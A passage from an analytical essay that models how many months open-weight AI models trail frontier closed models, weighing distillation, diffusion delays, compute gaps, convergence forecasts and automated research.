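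Distillation has to account for much of the catch-up instead. The table shows how large the saving *m* must be to produce a given lag. It assumes that the compute gap is tenfold and that each year efficiency grows tenfold and compute grows 2.5-fold.

| Diffusion delay | 3-month lag | 4-month lag | 6-month lag | 9-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 | None needed |
| 3 months | 7.9 | 6.1 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
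| 5 months | 11.7 | 8.9 | 5.2 | 2.3 |

The choice of *g* has little effect on the required saving here. With a three-month delay and a four-month lag, lowering *g* from ten to three raises the saving only from 6.1 to 6.7. Assuming fivefold compute growth instead, with *g* at ten, lowers the saving to 4.8.

Guesses about distillation put the saving at several-fold, probably less than tenfold. For open-weight models to lag by only four months, the saving would have to be near the top of that range, unless methods spread almost immediately. Lags of six to nine months require only modest savings, even if methods take five months to spread, as was typical of the fastest-spreading published methods.

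That longer range is closer to the stricter measurements. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag rises to six months under a stricter test of whether two models are level, and lags on private benchmarks are eight or ten months. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models, open and closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. Lambert considers six to nine months by far the most likely future lag for the best open models.

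Individual scores in Epoch AI's data suggest the same. Kimi K2.5 was still below GPT-5 in January 2026. Its successor, Kimi K2.6, passed GPT-5 with an ECI score of 151.6, but it came out in April, more than eight months after GPT-5. The average gap of eight ECI points also represents more than four months of progress. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, 16 points above GPT-5, which came out about 13 months earlier. At that pace, gaining eight points takes about six and a half months.

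So the three- to four-month estimates probably understate how far open-weight models lag. This is a judgement about plausibility rather than a proof, because many combinations of the formula's five inputs give the same lag. For example, a fivefold compute gap, a threefold saving from distillation and a three-month delay would also give four months.

Some followers have also caught up without using compute more efficiently than the leader did. According to TIME, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4, and Epoch AI's 2024 report put the general lag at about a year. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Because Meta caught up by using more compute, the 16-month lag is weak evidence of how fast methods spread.

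### If the compute gap widens

The constant lag depends on a constant compute gap. If the leader's compute grows by a factor *s*₁ each year and the follower's by a smaller factor *s*₂, the lag grows every year by

ln(*s*₁/*s*₂) / [ln *s*₂ + ln *g*] years.

If the leader's training compute grew fivefold a year, the follower's 2.5-fold and training efficiency tenfold, the lag would grow by about 2.6 months every year.

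It is uncertain whether this is happening. In Epoch AI's essay, Anson Ho writes that the gap in training compute has grown, though not dramatically. He weakly guesses that the gap in total compute has stayed about the same, and thinks this is why the gap in capability has too. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the change in the lag from three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026 as a slight widening. The example above would predict an increase of a month and a half over those seven months, but the change in Epoch AI's method could explain the reported change just as well.

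Chinese developers, who now make most of the leading open-weight models, may find it hard to keep up with the growth in American computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei has no access to foreign memory chips. The gap between Chinese and American developers is smaller than this comparison suggests, because Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips that they own, rent abroad or obtain through smuggling. Epoch AI found trade records consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips reaching China through Malaysia. Ho thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but is much less certain about the longer term.

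### Whether followers can draw level

Ho concludes that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't compete at the frontier through efficiency alone. Of the routes he considers, only distillation clearly favours them, and he doesn't expect it to close the gap. To judge how much replication helps, he cites a study in which a firm's market value rose by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10%. He acknowledges that market value isn't directly comparable with compute, but the effect seems too small to make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

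Under the formula, *m* would have to equal *R* · *g*ᵈ for a follower to match the leader's newest model with no lag. With a tenfold compute gap, tenfold efficiency growth a year and a three-month delay, the required saving is 18-fold. Nobody has shown a saving that large across a broad range of skills. A lag of only a few months requires a much smaller saving, so it is compatible with Ho's conclusion.

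Ho doesn't rule out that a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change this. Lambert thinks open models could win through a fundamental innovation, such as a way to merge separately trained expert models or to cut training costs by a factor of 100 or more. But if the leaders could also use a cheaper method, they would apply it to their larger runs and restore their lead.

The opposing forecast comes from Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They argue that even a developer with a small fixed budget will eventually perform nearly as well as the leaders. They start from a scaling law for the loss, the error in predicting text:

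loss = 1070 · *C*⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵ + 1.7.

The loss can't fall below 1.7, and each further reduction takes more compute than the last. Cheaper hardware and better methods multiply every developer's effective compute by 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.9 a year. The leader also raises its spending 3.6-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. The gap in loss first widens, because the leader improves faster, and then narrows as the leader approaches the floor. If *h* is the shared yearly growth, *i* the growth in the leader's spending and *a* the exponent 0.155, the gap is widest after

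ln[ln(*h* · *i*)/ln *h*] / (*a* · ln *i*) ≈ 3.3 years.

The result depends heavily on the scaling law. With the 2020 law from Kaplan and colleagues, whose exponent is 0.057, the paper puts the peak at about ten years.

The lag can grow even during this kind of convergence. In the paper's example, the follower takes about 1.9 years to reach the level of effective compute that the leader reaches in one. The follower therefore falls about 11 months further behind for each year of the leader's progress. The difference in loss still shrinks towards zero, because further increases in compute lower loss by less and less.

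Whether such a small difference matters depends on the task. *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, written a year later by some of the same researchers, proves that if a measure of performance has a ceiling, a developer whose compute grows exponentially but more slowly than the leader's always converges on the leader's performance. Without a ceiling, the gap generally closes only if the measure rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

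The paper gives the example of two software engineers. One checks an agent's code every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible. Because accuracy can't exceed 100%, this engineer will eventually notice little difference between cheap and expensive models. The other wants to give the agent ever longer tasks, so the leader's advantage can last. Gains in accuracy can also stay valuable near 100% if the user cares about each further reduction in errors. Under the paper's assumptions, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute.

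The ECI resembles the measures without a ceiling, because its underlying scale rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. The gap in points between two models therefore stays constant if the ratio of their compute does, and grows if that ratio grows. This fits the steady lag better than the forecast of convergence does.

The early data that Gundlach and colleagues examined were mixed. On MMLU-Pro, the best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had moved much closer to the best models at any price. But among models of a fixed size, which they used as a rough stand-in for fixed training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow. They also warn that their model may not apply to reinforcement learning or training on synthetic data, both of which leading developers now rely on, because these methods can teach skills beyond predicting human text.

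The two forecasts conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Ho asks who will have the best model, while Gundlach and colleagues ask when a modest budget will be good enough. The second question matters more for a capability that becomes dangerous once a model passes some threshold, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* also makes this point, and concludes that limits on a rival's compute would delay such a capability but not prevent it permanently. Ho's conclusion is better supported for open-weight developers competing with the leaders over the next few years, because the gap may widen before it closes even on measures with a ceiling.

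### Automated research inside the leading laboratories

Leaders may also use AI to speed up their own research. Pilz and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023, noting that leaders could deploy more and better automated workers than others could afford. Ho wrote in April 2026 that the gains from using AI in research were perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and that this would probably change within a few years.

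In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. Epoch AI had also found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. These figures measure spending and programming, so they don't show how much faster training methods are improving.

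The effect on the lag depends on whether the new methods spread. Suppose automated research raises *g* from ten to a hundred for everyone, with a tenfold compute gap, fivefold compute growth and a three-month delay. The lag falls from about nine months to just under seven, but the leader's advantage in effective compute grows from 18-fold to 32-fold. The advantage grows because the three-month delay now puts a follower behind by a factor of 3.2 instead of 1.8.

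If leaders keep the new methods private, the lag grows instead. If efficiency improved 20-fold a year at the leader and tenfold elsewhere, a follower would fall about two months further behind each year. If the leader's efficiency improved a hundredfold a year, the follower would fall seven months further behind each year. In the formula, this is a diffusion delay that keeps growing.

Automation could lengthen or shorten the delay. When AI agents find a method inside one company, fewer employees may know it who could later take it to another employer, and a leading company can keep its best research model to itself. But followers can also use agents, including open-weight ones, to reconstruct a method from hints and test many versions of it.

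The need for experiments may limit how far this goes. Epoch AI argued in a February essay that it may be hard to improve methods quickly without also scaling up training compute, because some methods show their value only in large runs. If ideas become easy to produce but experiments remain expensive, the relevant gap is in research compute, on which OpenAI spent 23 times as much as Zhipu and 35 times as much as MiniMax. Dividing work among millions of automated researchers and combining their results could also be difficult, according to a July 2026 report listed by Epoch AI. This would hold back the leaders most, since they would have the most researchers to coordinate.

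A sudden acceleration inside a leading laboratory would take time to show up in the measured lag, because open-weight models would at first keep matching closed models from before the acceleration at about the usual interval. If the lag were six months, it would start to grow only about six months after the laboratory released its first faster-improving models. The gap in points between the best closed and open-weight models would widen as soon as those models came out.
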